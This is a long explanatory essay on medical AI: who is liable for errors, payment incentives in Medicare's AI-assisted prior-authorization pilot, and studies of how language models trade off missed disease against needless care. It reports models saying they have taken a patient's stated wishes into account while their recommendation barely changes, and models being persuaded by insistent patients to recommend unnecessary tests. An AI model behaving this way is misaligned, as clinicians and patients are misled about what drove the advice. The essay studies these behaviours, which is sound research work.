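There is little case law on medical AI so far, according to *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?*, a guide from Sermo, a company that runs a network for doctors. Based on earlier cases about electronic health records, Sermo expects courts to ask whether the doctor examined the software's advice critically and whether relying on it was reasonable. The trade publication epocrates notes that regulation and liability both assume a supervising human, and that insurers have no way to pay for care that no human supervises.

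Legislators have mostly kept that assumption. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets doctors use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it.

Patients can also try to sue the developer. Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed American lawsuits over software in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* and found that plaintiffs struggle to prove that a program's design was defective. Developers also use contracts to pass liability on to hospitals, so Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate those terms. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes claims against developers easier by treating software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

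Some insurers want to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has released optional clauses for 2026 that exclude injuries caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. Doctors' malpractice policies are separate, but a hospital or developer whose policy includes such a clause could be uninsured for some claims.

### Who should answer for the decision?

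The law assumes that a doctor makes the final decision, but some people think patients would be better off if AI made it. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (August 2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argued that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at drawing out relevant information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI alone to overtake doctors who use AI, because people tend to make results worse when they correct a system that outperforms them. They also expect doctors to lose skill as they rely more on AI.

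eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* notes that two people who wrote with Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and former White House adviser, may have a financial interest in the answer. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist, and Neal Khosla heads a health technology company. Doctors have an interest too. In a survey eMarketer cites, 99% of doctors said doctors should keep final authority over an AI's recommendations.

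The argument about corrections is stronger than it may seem, but it depends on which cases the doctor overrides. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor overrides it in 10. If the AI was right in six of those ten and the doctor in three, together they get 87 right, fewer than the AI alone. But suppose the doctor overrides the AI only on learning something it didn't know, such as that the patient had a bleeding ulcer last month. The AI might then have been right in two of the ten and the doctor in eight, so together they get 96 right. We can't tell from the AI's higher overall accuracy which example is closer to the truth. According to Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), Emanuel thinks doctors who overrule AI are likely to make more mistakes.

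A treatment can follow the guidelines and still be wrong for someone like Susan, whose surgeon removed her breast when she would have preferred hormone therapy. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* by Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, a doctor at Harvard. They argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and that good doctors often depart from the technically correct answer. When a doctor does so, someone has to take responsibility for the result.

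Parsons and Rodman think only a clinician can do that. In their view, accountability is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in how it turns out. A doctor who must answer for the outcome weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". One who expects to see the patient again also considers how to preserve the relationship if things go badly.

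The evidence on defensive medicine weakens this argument. A doctor with something to lose weighs the options differently, partly by giving extra weight to mistakes that lead to lawsuits. The woman with the breast lump might get advice closer to her own threshold for a biopsy from a system that had nothing to lose. A doctor who expects to see her again has a better kind of stake, because that doctor has a reason to care about her regret over a needless biopsy as well as a missed cancer.

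Accountability also doesn't have to rest with a person. A developer could compensate injured patients, and the prospect of paying would give it a reason to make its AI safer. But the developer would then fear lawsuits, as doctors do, and might set the AI to recommend more biopsies than patients want. Patients would also have nobody to explain why the AI had or hadn't treated them as exceptions.

Other critics of Emanuel and colleagues put more weight on what patients want from a doctor. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Some patients might, if the model were less likely than a doctor to miss a clot. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, agrees with Emanuel and colleagues that AI will learn to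 make sense of messy real cases. But he thinks they neglect what doctors offer besides diagnosis and treatment, and how much patients will keep valuing it.

### How payment steers an AI

Lawsuits are only one of the pressures on whoever chooses and configures an AI. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) describes how the way developers charge for AI can influence care. If a developer earns a fee each time a hospital uses its screening tool, both may profit from unnecessary screening. If the developer receives a share of what an insurer saves, it profits when the insurer refuses care.

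An accurate diagnosis can be profitable even if nobody acts on it. Some American insurers receive more money for members with more serious diagnoses, and Jain and colleagues cite allegations that companies used screening tools to add diagnoses to patients' records without providing further care. They also cite a ProPublica investigation of an algorithm for reviewing treatment requests. Users could adjust the algorithm to produce more refusals, and its sellers promised to save $3 for every $1 spent. This adjustment is much like changing a treatment threshold, except that the patient and doctor don't make the change.

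### Medicare's experiment with AI review

The clearest current example is WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the American government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or disabled. Traditional Medicare has rarely required approval before treatment. Since January 2026, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have had to either request approval for 13 services or have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays. The services include spinal injections for pain, nerve stimulators and some knee operations. Private companies use AI to help review the requests.

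The companies' pay depends on what they refuse. Under the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a company may earn a share of a service's average cost when it refuses a request that doesn't meet Medicare's rules. It earns nothing if a resubmission or appeal overturns the refusal, and it can earn only one payment per patient for each service. By contrast, Medicare pays its usual contractors the cost of carrying out their reviews, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's spending watchdog.

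The digital-rights group EFF says the companies receive up to 20% of the savings. Records it obtained by suing CMS show that low scores for accuracy and speed reduce a company's pay by only 5–10%.

Suppose a service costs $1,000, and 150 of 1,000 requests for it don't meet the rules. A careful company refuses those 150 and earns up to $200 for each, or $30,000. A careless company refuses 300, half of them wrongly, and doctors get 50 of the wrong refusals overturned. After a 10% penalty, it earns up to $180 for each of the 250 refusals that stand, or $45,000. The careless company does better unless its extra costs or further sanctions from CMS make up the difference.

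CMS also audits decisions, and it can withhold all payment or remove a company from the pilot. Doctors can resubmit requests as often as they like, and the companies bear the cost of reviewing them. A clinician must review every refusal, but EFF points out that an AI's recommendation can influence that clinician.

CMS also has a good argument for reviewing these services at all. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which can encourage unnecessary care, as Yaver (2026) acknowledges in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* points out that needless procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection. The pilot leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged and excludes emergencies and services that would be dangerous to delay. If fees make doctors' thresholds for treatment too low, a reviewer with the opposite incentive could in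 principle bring decisions closer to what patients need.

The clearest effect so far has been delay. CMS expects most decisions within three days, but EFF found a request that had waited 83 days. According to RISE Health's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays*, procedures in Washington state that used to take about two weeks from request to completion now often take four to eight weeks. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma rancher who spent 10 hours on the road, over two trips, to get one spinal injection.

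Much of the delay had little to do with AI. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS sent letters warning four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable patterns of refusals. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. Ohio's company hadn't finished its software when the pilot began, and told CMS that it would approve every request until the software was ready.

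It is harder to tell whether the refusals were wrong. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them refused more than it approved. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that 62% of requests in Texas were approved on first submission and 84% after a doctor at the company reviewed them. So more than half of the requests that didn't pass at first were approved later, perhaps because the first check was too strict or because paperwork was missing. Private Medicare plans approve over 92% of requests at least in part, but they review a different mix of services. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish whether anyone lost necessary care. Researchers would have to follow the patients whose requests were refused to find out.

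Congress has not settled the matter either. The Senate voted 46 to 50 in July against taking up a repeal. A House committee approved a ban on funding, but the ban has not become law.

### One probability and four thresholds

An insurer's financial interest raises the threshold for a biopsy, while a doctor's fear of lawsuits lowers it. Suppose the insurer of the woman with the breast lump gives her losses full weight but also counts the price of each biopsy as a loss of 3. Its threshold is then (1 + 3)/20, or 20%. The table compares the decisions for her and for another patient with the same preferences but a 10% chance of cancer.

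| Whose loss | Threshold | 4% chance of cancer | 10% chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 5% | No biopsy | Biopsy |
| Doctor who fears a lawsuit | 2.5% | Biopsy | Biopsy |
| Doctor who also earns a fee | 1.25% | Biopsy | Biopsy |
| Insurer | 20% | No biopsy | No biopsy |

The money the insurer saves could pay for someone else's care, so the insurer isn't necessarily being selfish. But an AI that used the insurer's threshold would deny the second patient a biopsy she has good reason to want. An AI that learned from the doctors' decisions would give the first patient a biopsy she doesn't want, and anyone who inferred her values from those decisions would think she feared cancer more than she does. Both AIs could do this even if their probabilities were perfectly calibrated and they served the insurer or the doctor faithfully.

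## How language models weigh errors and values today

A language model that recommends a scan, or tells someone to stay at home, acts on some loss even if nobody has stated one. It may have learned that loss from medical texts, from the doctors whose decisions those texts describe, or from later training. Researchers can look for it by giving models cases and seeing which way the models err. They can also state a loss and check whether the advice changes. Newer models now outperform nearly all of those in the studies below, so the kinds of failure matter more than the exact figures.

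### The cut-off nobody chose

In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested four models that anyone can download and examine. They used two versions of Qwen-2.5, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (adjustable settings), and two of Llama-3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion. All four are old and small compared with the leading models of 2026. Each model had to classify the diabetes risk of 768 women in a public dataset as high or low, using eight facts about each woman, such as her age, blood sugar and body mass index.

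When the prompt said nothing about costs, all four models leaned towards "high".

| Model | Women with diabetes rated high | Women without diabetes rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98% | 72% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 51% |

About 35% of the women in this dataset had diabetes. Among 1,000 women with the same rate of diabetes, Qwen-2.5-7B would catch about 17 more cases than Llama-3.1-70B and raise about 124 more false alarms, or roughly seven for each extra case. Its answers are better only for someone who thinks a missed case is more than seven times as bad as a false alarm. A doctor who sees only the word "high" can't tell that the answer reflects a tradeoff between missed cases and false alarms.

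When the prompt described the two errors as equally bad, all four models shifted towards "low". That would make sense if they normally treat a missed case as the worse error, though any mention of how bad the errors were might have had the same effect.

### Telling a model the cost ratio

Liu and colleagues then varied the stated severity of the two errors, using 11 ratios that ranged from a missed case being 20 times as bad as a false alarm to the reverse. They worded each ratio in three ways.

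The treatment threshold is 33% if a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and 4.8% if it is 20 times as bad. A woman with a 10% risk should therefore go from "low" to "high" when the ratio rises from 2 to 20. The researchers checked only whether raising the weight on a missed case from 2 to 20 made "high" more likely, and whether raising the weight on a false alarm by the same amount made it less likely. They didn't require the models to get the threshold right.

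Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed. These were the two larger models with the original wording, which described "the cost of a false negative" as a multiple of the cost of a false positive. Both models failed when the prompt expressed the same ratio in other words. With one wording, Qwen-2.5-32B became less likely to answer "high" as the prompt gave missed cases more weight.

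The models had the information they needed. Liu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers inside each model as it processed a prompt. The classifiers could separate women with and without diabetes about as well as standard statistical methods, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.83. They could also identify which error was more serious according to the prompt. This is trivial early in processing, since the prompts contain different words, but the classifiers could still do it when the answer began to form.

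However, a larger number had much the same effect on the models' internal states whichever error it described. The models seem to have encoded that some error was serious without reliably linking that to the right error. This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers observed the internal states but didn't alter them to see whether the answers changed.

The models also had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. A current reasoning model could calculate a threshold of 1/21 and compare the woman's risk with it. But in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, larger models also failed to act on a stated penalty for wrong answers.

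### Too much care for mild cases, too little for emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within weeks, about 40 million people a day were using it, according to OpenAI figures in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). One of its uses is triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care.

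*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 60 descriptions of patients, each in 16 versions. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each version. Three doctors decided the correct level from medical guidelines, and for half of the descriptions they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table covers the other half, which had a single correct answer.

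| Correct advice | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to an emergency department now | 48% | 52% | – |

ChatGPT Health told people to see a doctor in 83 cases where they could have stayed at home, and it failed to send people to an emergency department in 33 cases. The 33 errors are the bigger problem for anyone who thinks a missed emergency is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a needless appointment.

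No single weighting of missed disease against needless care explains both results. Giving missed disease a heavy weight would account for the needless appointments, but it should also have sent more people to the emergency department. Instead, the answers drifted towards the middle of the scale. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest, in their replies to the journal's reviewers, that very mild and very serious cases may be underrepresented in the training data. An unsure model will also tend to pick a middle level if its training penalised errors more the further they were from the right level, regardless of the harm to the patient.

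In one of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health sometimes identified the condition correctly but recommended the wrong action. The patient, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes, had blood results that indicated diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In 5 of 16 runs, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. Its explanations in these runs identified the condition, in one case as "early or mild", but cited the patient's alertness and stable readings as reassuring. These answers would have earned full marks on a test of diagnosis. Oddly, ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in all 16 runs when the description left out the blood results.

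The 52% figure comes from 64 answers about only two conditions, each described with and without test results, and 28 of the 33 missed emergencies were asthma attacks. After reviewers objected that this was very few cases, the researchers added strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the main artery from the heart. ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in all 128 of these runs. It therefore handled textbook emergencies well but had trouble with a patient who was getting worse while still able to speak in full sentences.

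In the test, the advice also depended somewhat on how other people described the symptoms. In the cases with two acceptable answers, the advice shifted in 13% of runs when the prompt included a comment that could sway it, such as someone playing down the symptoms, compared with 3% of runs without one. About half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care. Two people with the same illness might therefore get different advice if one lives alone and the other lives with a dismissive relative.

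### How the answer format changes the score

OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors. The prompts did differ from ordinary conversation, because they required the model to pick a letter from A to D even if it would normally ask a question first.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the answer format mattered, starting with five models and 17 cases of their own. In one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the count rose from 0 to 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

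An early version of the paper concluded that the format was to blame, not the models' ability. The researchers then ran Ramaswamy and colleagues' own 60 cases on six models, all more capable than the one behind ChatGPT Health at the time of the original test. They withdrew the general claim because of the results.

| Prompt and answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|
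| Original prompt, letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style message, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, letter | 84.4% | 21% |

This time, choosing a letter led to fewer missed emergencies. The 17% isn't directly comparable with the original 52%, because the researchers ran only the basic version of each case. On those versions, ChatGPT Health had missed one emergency in four. So the later models may have done somewhat better, but four cases are too few to be sure.

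The answers behind the 50% figure are less alarming than the figure suggests. None of them told a patient with an emergency to wait for weeks or stay at home. For possible ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now, see someone the same day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then converted each answer into a letter, and they often scored this advice as "within 24–48 hours".

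Such an answer is a plan to test first and treat according to the result. As Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds imply, that can be better than acting at once or waiting, especially when the test is a quick finger prick at home. In about 60% of all the free answers, the model made some of its advice depend on information it didn't have, and in 37% it asked the patient a question. The evaluation could not reward either, because it ended before the patient could reply.

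The answers marked correct are also open to dispute. A doctor who reviewed some of the hardest answers considered 20 of 23 safe, often disagreed with the official level of urgency, and didn't think the asthma patients clearly needed an emergency department. If experts set different thresholds for sending the same patient to hospital, some of the "missed emergencies" are disagreements about how bad a needless trip is. However, this was one doctor's opinion of a small sample. A patient who delays because the advice sounded less urgent may also die or become too ill to ask again.

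Changing the instructions made about as much difference as changing the format. When the researchers told the models to reason like a frontline clinician, and to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon someone must see the patient, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy and GPT-5.4 reached 88.3%. These were the highest scores in the study, though each came from a single run. Whoever writes a medical chatbot's instructions can therefore move its threshold without retraining it.

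In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the format effect inside three small open models. While a model was processing the patient's description, a simple classifier could detect from the model's internal state whether the case might need emergency care, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.95 in both formats. Just before the model chose a letter, this had fallen to between 0.84 and 0.87 in two of the models and to chance in the third. At that point, the internal signals that the researchers had linked to medical content were inactive, and signals linked to the multiple-choice instructions dominated.

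So the problem seems to lie in turning information about the patient into a choice, as it did in the experiment with stated costs. Free answers raised the smallest model's accuracy by 17 percentage points but lowered the other two models' by 10 and 7. When the researchers altered some of the smallest model's internal signals, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed, so they haven't found the cause.

### Unnecessary tests

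Triage evaluations show how models balance missed emergencies against needless visits. The balance is subtler when ordering medical tests, because an extra test can seem harmless. Researchers at Clalit, an Israeli health service, and Ben-Gurion University gave six commercial language models situations in which guidelines advise against a test. The models recommended an unnecessary test in only 5.4% of cases, according to *מודלי שפה ממליצים רק לעתים רחוקות על בדיקות מיותרות* (Blizovsky, 2026), which reports on the study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*.

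The guidelines came from Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which medical societies list tests and treatments that patients often don't need. *AI Models Curb Low-Value Care Lapses* (Yesil, 2026) reports that most of the unnecessary recommendations were for thyroid ultrasounds. These errors matter because cheap thyroid scans led to thousands of needless operations in South Korea.

The models made most of their errors on subjects where doctors disagree, and may have learned that disagreement from medical texts. Some of these tests may also be reasonable for patients who would worry a great deal without them, in which case the guideline answer isn't right for everyone.

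A patient who demands a test might get one more often than these figures suggest. Gueta (2026), in *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק?*, notes that the researchers didn't test how the models respond to someone who insists. Dean Ariel, a family doctor at Clalit who took part in the research, said that models have become much better at keeping to their advice when they detect a danger, but that people can still eventually persuade them to change it. This could be a fault or a strength, depending on whether the patient has a considered preference or a mistaken belief about what the test can do.

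Another study from the same month seems to suggest the opposite. In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, Xi (2026) found that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians chose.

Both results can be true. Choosing Wisely covers tests that experts have publicly criticised, so a model can learn to avoid them by name but still order many others that look reasonable in isolation. A doctor's plan may also leave out tests needed only if the first results are unclear, while a model asked for a plan may list them all at once. Higher costs don't show that patients would be worse off, because some of the extra tests might find treatable disease. But a model that gives little weight to a test's harm and price would produce this pattern, even if its diagnoses were excellent.

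### Choices that divide doctors

Some decisions have no correct answer in any guideline. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 of them in a benchmark called ValuePrism. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. Doctors reviewed 110 cases drafted by a language model, rejected 60, and edited about half of the rest.

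Twelve language models chose between the two options in each of the 50 cases ten times, and 25 American doctors chose once per case. In 24 cases, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the doctors. But a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and it was no less consistent in the cases that divided the doctors most.

Each doctor answered only once, so this doesn't show that a model is more rigid than a doctor. A doctor who faced the same case ten times might also choose the same option every time. The difference matters because many people use the same model. If doctors split 55 to 45 on a case and 100 patients each see a different doctor, about 45 will get the less popular advice. If all 100 ask the same model, probably all or nearly all of them will get the same advice, and they are unlikely to hear a different opinion by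 asking again.

Not every study has found such consistency. Models' recommendations varied in a study by Landon and colleagues (2025) of difficult decisions about hospital patients, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The cases in ValuePrism may leave less room for variation because they allow only two options and make it hard to postpone the decision.

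To estimate which values guided the choices, Chandak and colleagues labelled each option by whether it promotes, violates or leaves alone four principles of medical ethics. These are autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness to everyone concerned). They scored the labels +1, −1 and 0, and subtracted the second option's scores from the first's to get a difference, d, for each principle. They then found the weights, w, that best fitted the choices in

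ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

where p is the share of times that a model or a group of doctors chose the first option. Someone who keeps choosing what the patient wants, even at a cost to the other principles, gets a large weight for autonomy. The researchers finally converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the doctors as a group. Eight of the 12 models had profiles within the range of the individual doctors' profiles. For the other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, autonomy's share was only 6–13%. A patient who wants to refuse a treatment might therefore get less support from one of these four than from most of the doctors.

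But the shares depend heavily on the labels. When eight other doctors relabelled the options, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the labels. With the new labels, the principle with the largest share stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models. The ranking of models by distance from the doctors changed much less, so the finding that GPT-5.2's choices were unlike these doctors' is more reliable than any finding about which principle its choices favoured most. OpenAI partly funded the research, but the results don't seem to favour its model.

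The doctors were unpaid volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, and may not represent American doctors, let alone patients. A model whose weights are close to theirs isn't necessarily better, since doctors often misjudge what patients want. The weights are also averages over very different cases, so a man with prostate cancer can't learn from them how a model would weigh a lower risk of the cancer spreading against a higher risk of impotence.

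Changing the facts about what people wanted affected the models' advice more than changing the wording did. When Chandak and colleagues reworded the cases without changing their meaning, three leading models switched recommendations less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when given the original case again. When the researchers reversed the values at stake, the models switched 23% of the time, so they still usually gave the same recommendation.

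### Mentioning a preference without following it

A doctor who knows what a patient wants can tell the model, and Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested how this affects the model's recommendation. Four models each read two cases based on real patients, one with cancer and one with chest discomfort. The prompt either stated no preference or included one of 12 statements about the patient's preferences, such as valuing quality of life more than length of life. The model then made a recommendation and rated the recommendation's aggressiveness from 1 to 5.

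Basu measured how far a stated preference moved this rating, as a share of the largest possible move, 4 points. Eight of the 12 statements should move the rating in a particular direction, so Basu also counted how often it moved that way.

| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average move (0 to 1) | Moved in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 75% |
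| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 63% |

All four models acknowledged the patient's preference every time, but on average the rating moved by only about half a point for Gemini 3 Pro and just over one point for DeepSeek-R1. (The paper's text also describes these moves as 3–7% of the maximum, which contradicts its own index of 13–27%.) The models' starting ratings differed by up to 1.5 points, more than any of these average moves, so for these two patients the choice of model could matter more than what the patient said.

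A model isn't always wrong to change its recommendation only slightly in response to a patient's preferences. Preferences should change a decision only when the patient is near the threshold, and someone with chest discomfort may need a heart tracing whatever they think about side effects. It is more worrying that a model can say it has taken the patient's wishes into account when its recommendation hasn't changed, because a doctor who reads that may see no need to check.

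The numbers from this pilot study are rough. Basu ran each combination only once. The models rated their own advice and no doctor checked the ratings, so one model may have given a 3 to the same treatment that another gave a 2.

Basu also tried six ways of changing the prompt to make GPT-5.2 more responsive. Asking it to list the patient's values before reasoning didn't help. Another change made the model score every treatment option against several criteria, and a third made it disclose its own default values. Each of these two raised the number of moves in the expected direction from four out of eight to five, which could easily be chance.

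### Rubric points as a loss

The way a developer scores a model probably influences its default loss. A right-or-wrong reward treats all errors alike, while a proper scoring rule weights them by threshold. Developers of health chatbots increasingly score them with rubrics that physicians write for each conversation.

The best-known example is OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025). It has 5,000 conversations, which Ramaswamy and colleagues describe as synthetic versions of situations that 262 physicians listed. OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside it. HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark for clinicians' work, also relies on physician-written rubrics.

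In HealthBench, a physician gives each rubric item between −10 and 10 points, positive for things a good answer should contain and negative for things it shouldn't. Another language model checks which items an answer meets. The score is the sum of the points for those items, divided by the sum of the positive points in the rubric.

Suppose someone writes in about sudden chest pain and breathlessness after a long flight, and a physician writes the following rubric. The items and points are invented.

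| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the person to get emergency care now | +10 |
| Asks about swelling or pain in one leg | +5 |
| Explains the possible causes in plain language | +5 |
| Recommends a test that wouldn't help | −4 |
| Says the pain is probably a pulled muscle | −8 |

A perfect answer earns 20 points out of 20. An otherwise perfect answer scores 50% if it leaves out the emergency advice and 80% if it adds a useless test. In this rubric, the penalty for the omission is therefore 2.5 times the penalty for the useless test (50 percentage points versus 20). That ratio affects the score even if nobody stated it or thought about it.

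The same number of points can also affect the score more in one conversation than in another. If the physician had added four more items worth 5 points each, the total would be 40, and leaving out the emergency advice would lower the score by only 25 percentage points, though the danger to the patient would be the same. So when a developer averages scores over all the conversations, a missed emergency counts for less if its rubric has more total points.

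Because points are whole numbers with a limited range, a single omission can count for at most ten times as much as a single excess. The first example, the woman with chest pain, called for a ratio of 20. A physician can get around this limit by writing several items about the same danger, but then the ratio depends on how many items the physician thought to write.

A physician's view of the treatment threshold also affects the rubric in another way, because the rubric scores advice using the description of the patient, not what later happens. If the person in the example had a 6% chance of a clot, a physician with a threshold of 5% would give points for recommending emergency care, while one with a threshold of 10% might take points away. A model trained on these rubrics would learn something like the physicians' average threshold, without being given any probabilities or told how harmful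 each kind of error is.

Omissions and excesses don't get equal attention either. An answer loses points for an unnecessary test only if the physician foresaw that test or wrote an item against unnecessary tests in general. An answer that suggests everything a careful doctor might consider will earn most of the positive points and may lose few. This may be one reason language models recommend more expensive care than doctors do, but the cost comparison didn't examine how developers trained the models.

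Rubrics are still better than counting correct diagnoses. They can penalise a missed emergency more than a clumsy explanation, reward a model for asking a question, and give credit for a plan that depends on the answer. They can even include what the patient wants, if the conversation mentions it. But Susan's surgeon never asked what she wanted. If a conversation about her cancer didn't mention it either, a physician might reasonably give 10 points for recommending surgery, and a model that earned them would have made the same mistake as the surgeon.

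## Whether AI can report probabilities and leave the values to others

Developers who don't want to choose a loss, even by accident through the points in a rubric, could build an AI that reports probabilities and recommends nothing. On this separation view, AI should supply predictions and leave the preferences to people. The AI would tell the woman with chest pain that she has a 6% chance of a clot. She and her doctor would then decide how much worse a missed clot is than a needless anticoagulant, and they would not have to enter their answer into the AI.

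### The case for separation

A true probability can be used with any loss function. If the probability of disease is 6%, a patient with a treatment threshold of 5% would choose treatment and one with a threshold of 10% would not. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) point out that daily aspirin and cardiac catheterisation carry very different risks, and that future treatments may carry risks nobody can foresee. A doctor who knew the true probability of heart disease could use it for all these decisions without anyone retraining the AI.

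Separating predictions from values also gives each task to whoever is better placed to do it. Bundorf and Polyakova (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 3*, think AI can greatly improve predictions but doubt that it can supply preferences. Software could recommend whatever satisfied similar patients in the past, but that assumes those patients chose well. If it imitated an expert instead, it would impose the expert's preferences on everyone. Bundorf and Polyakova expect doctors to spend more of their time helping patients work out what they want.

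Doctors need help with predictions. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 553 American clinicians, who typically put the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 50%, when the evidence suggests 3–9%. A doctor relying on the 50% estimate would give a patient bad advice even with a perfect understanding of her preferences.

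For *AI in medical diagnosis*, Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024) interviewed 17 dermatologists about diagnosing melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The researchers divide diagnosis into a prediction, which an AI could make, and a judgement, which they think should stay with the doctor. To be safe, one dermatologist would remove a mole that an AI classified as melanoma even if it looked harmless. That makes sense for someone who thinks a missed melanoma is far worse than a needless scar. But none of the 17 had used AI with patients, so the interviews show only how doctors expect this division of labour to work.

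### Does an AI have to accept anything?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't leave values to others:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must judge that the evidence is strong enough.
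4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Therefore scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

In Rudner's example, we would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers now call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

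The argument applies to an AI that answers "clot" or "no clot". Its evidence is never conclusive, so it needs a cut-off for how probable a clot must be before it answers "clot". Even a 50% cut-off, which looks neutral, implies that a missed clot and a false alarm are equally bad.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise. He thought scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, because the same hypothesis can matter to many decisions. We might want more evidence that a polio vaccine contains no active virus before giving it to children than before giving it to animals. A scientist who doesn't know how people will use the vaccine can't set a standard of evidence that suits both uses. An AI that reports a 6% chance of a clot follows Jeffrey's recommendation and avoids this problem.

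Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who gives a hypothesis a probability of 6% has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 6%. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. Jeffrey seems to be right about a single AI output. The program calculates 6% and displays it, and nobody has to decide whether the evidence favours 6% over 5% strongly enough to accept that figure.

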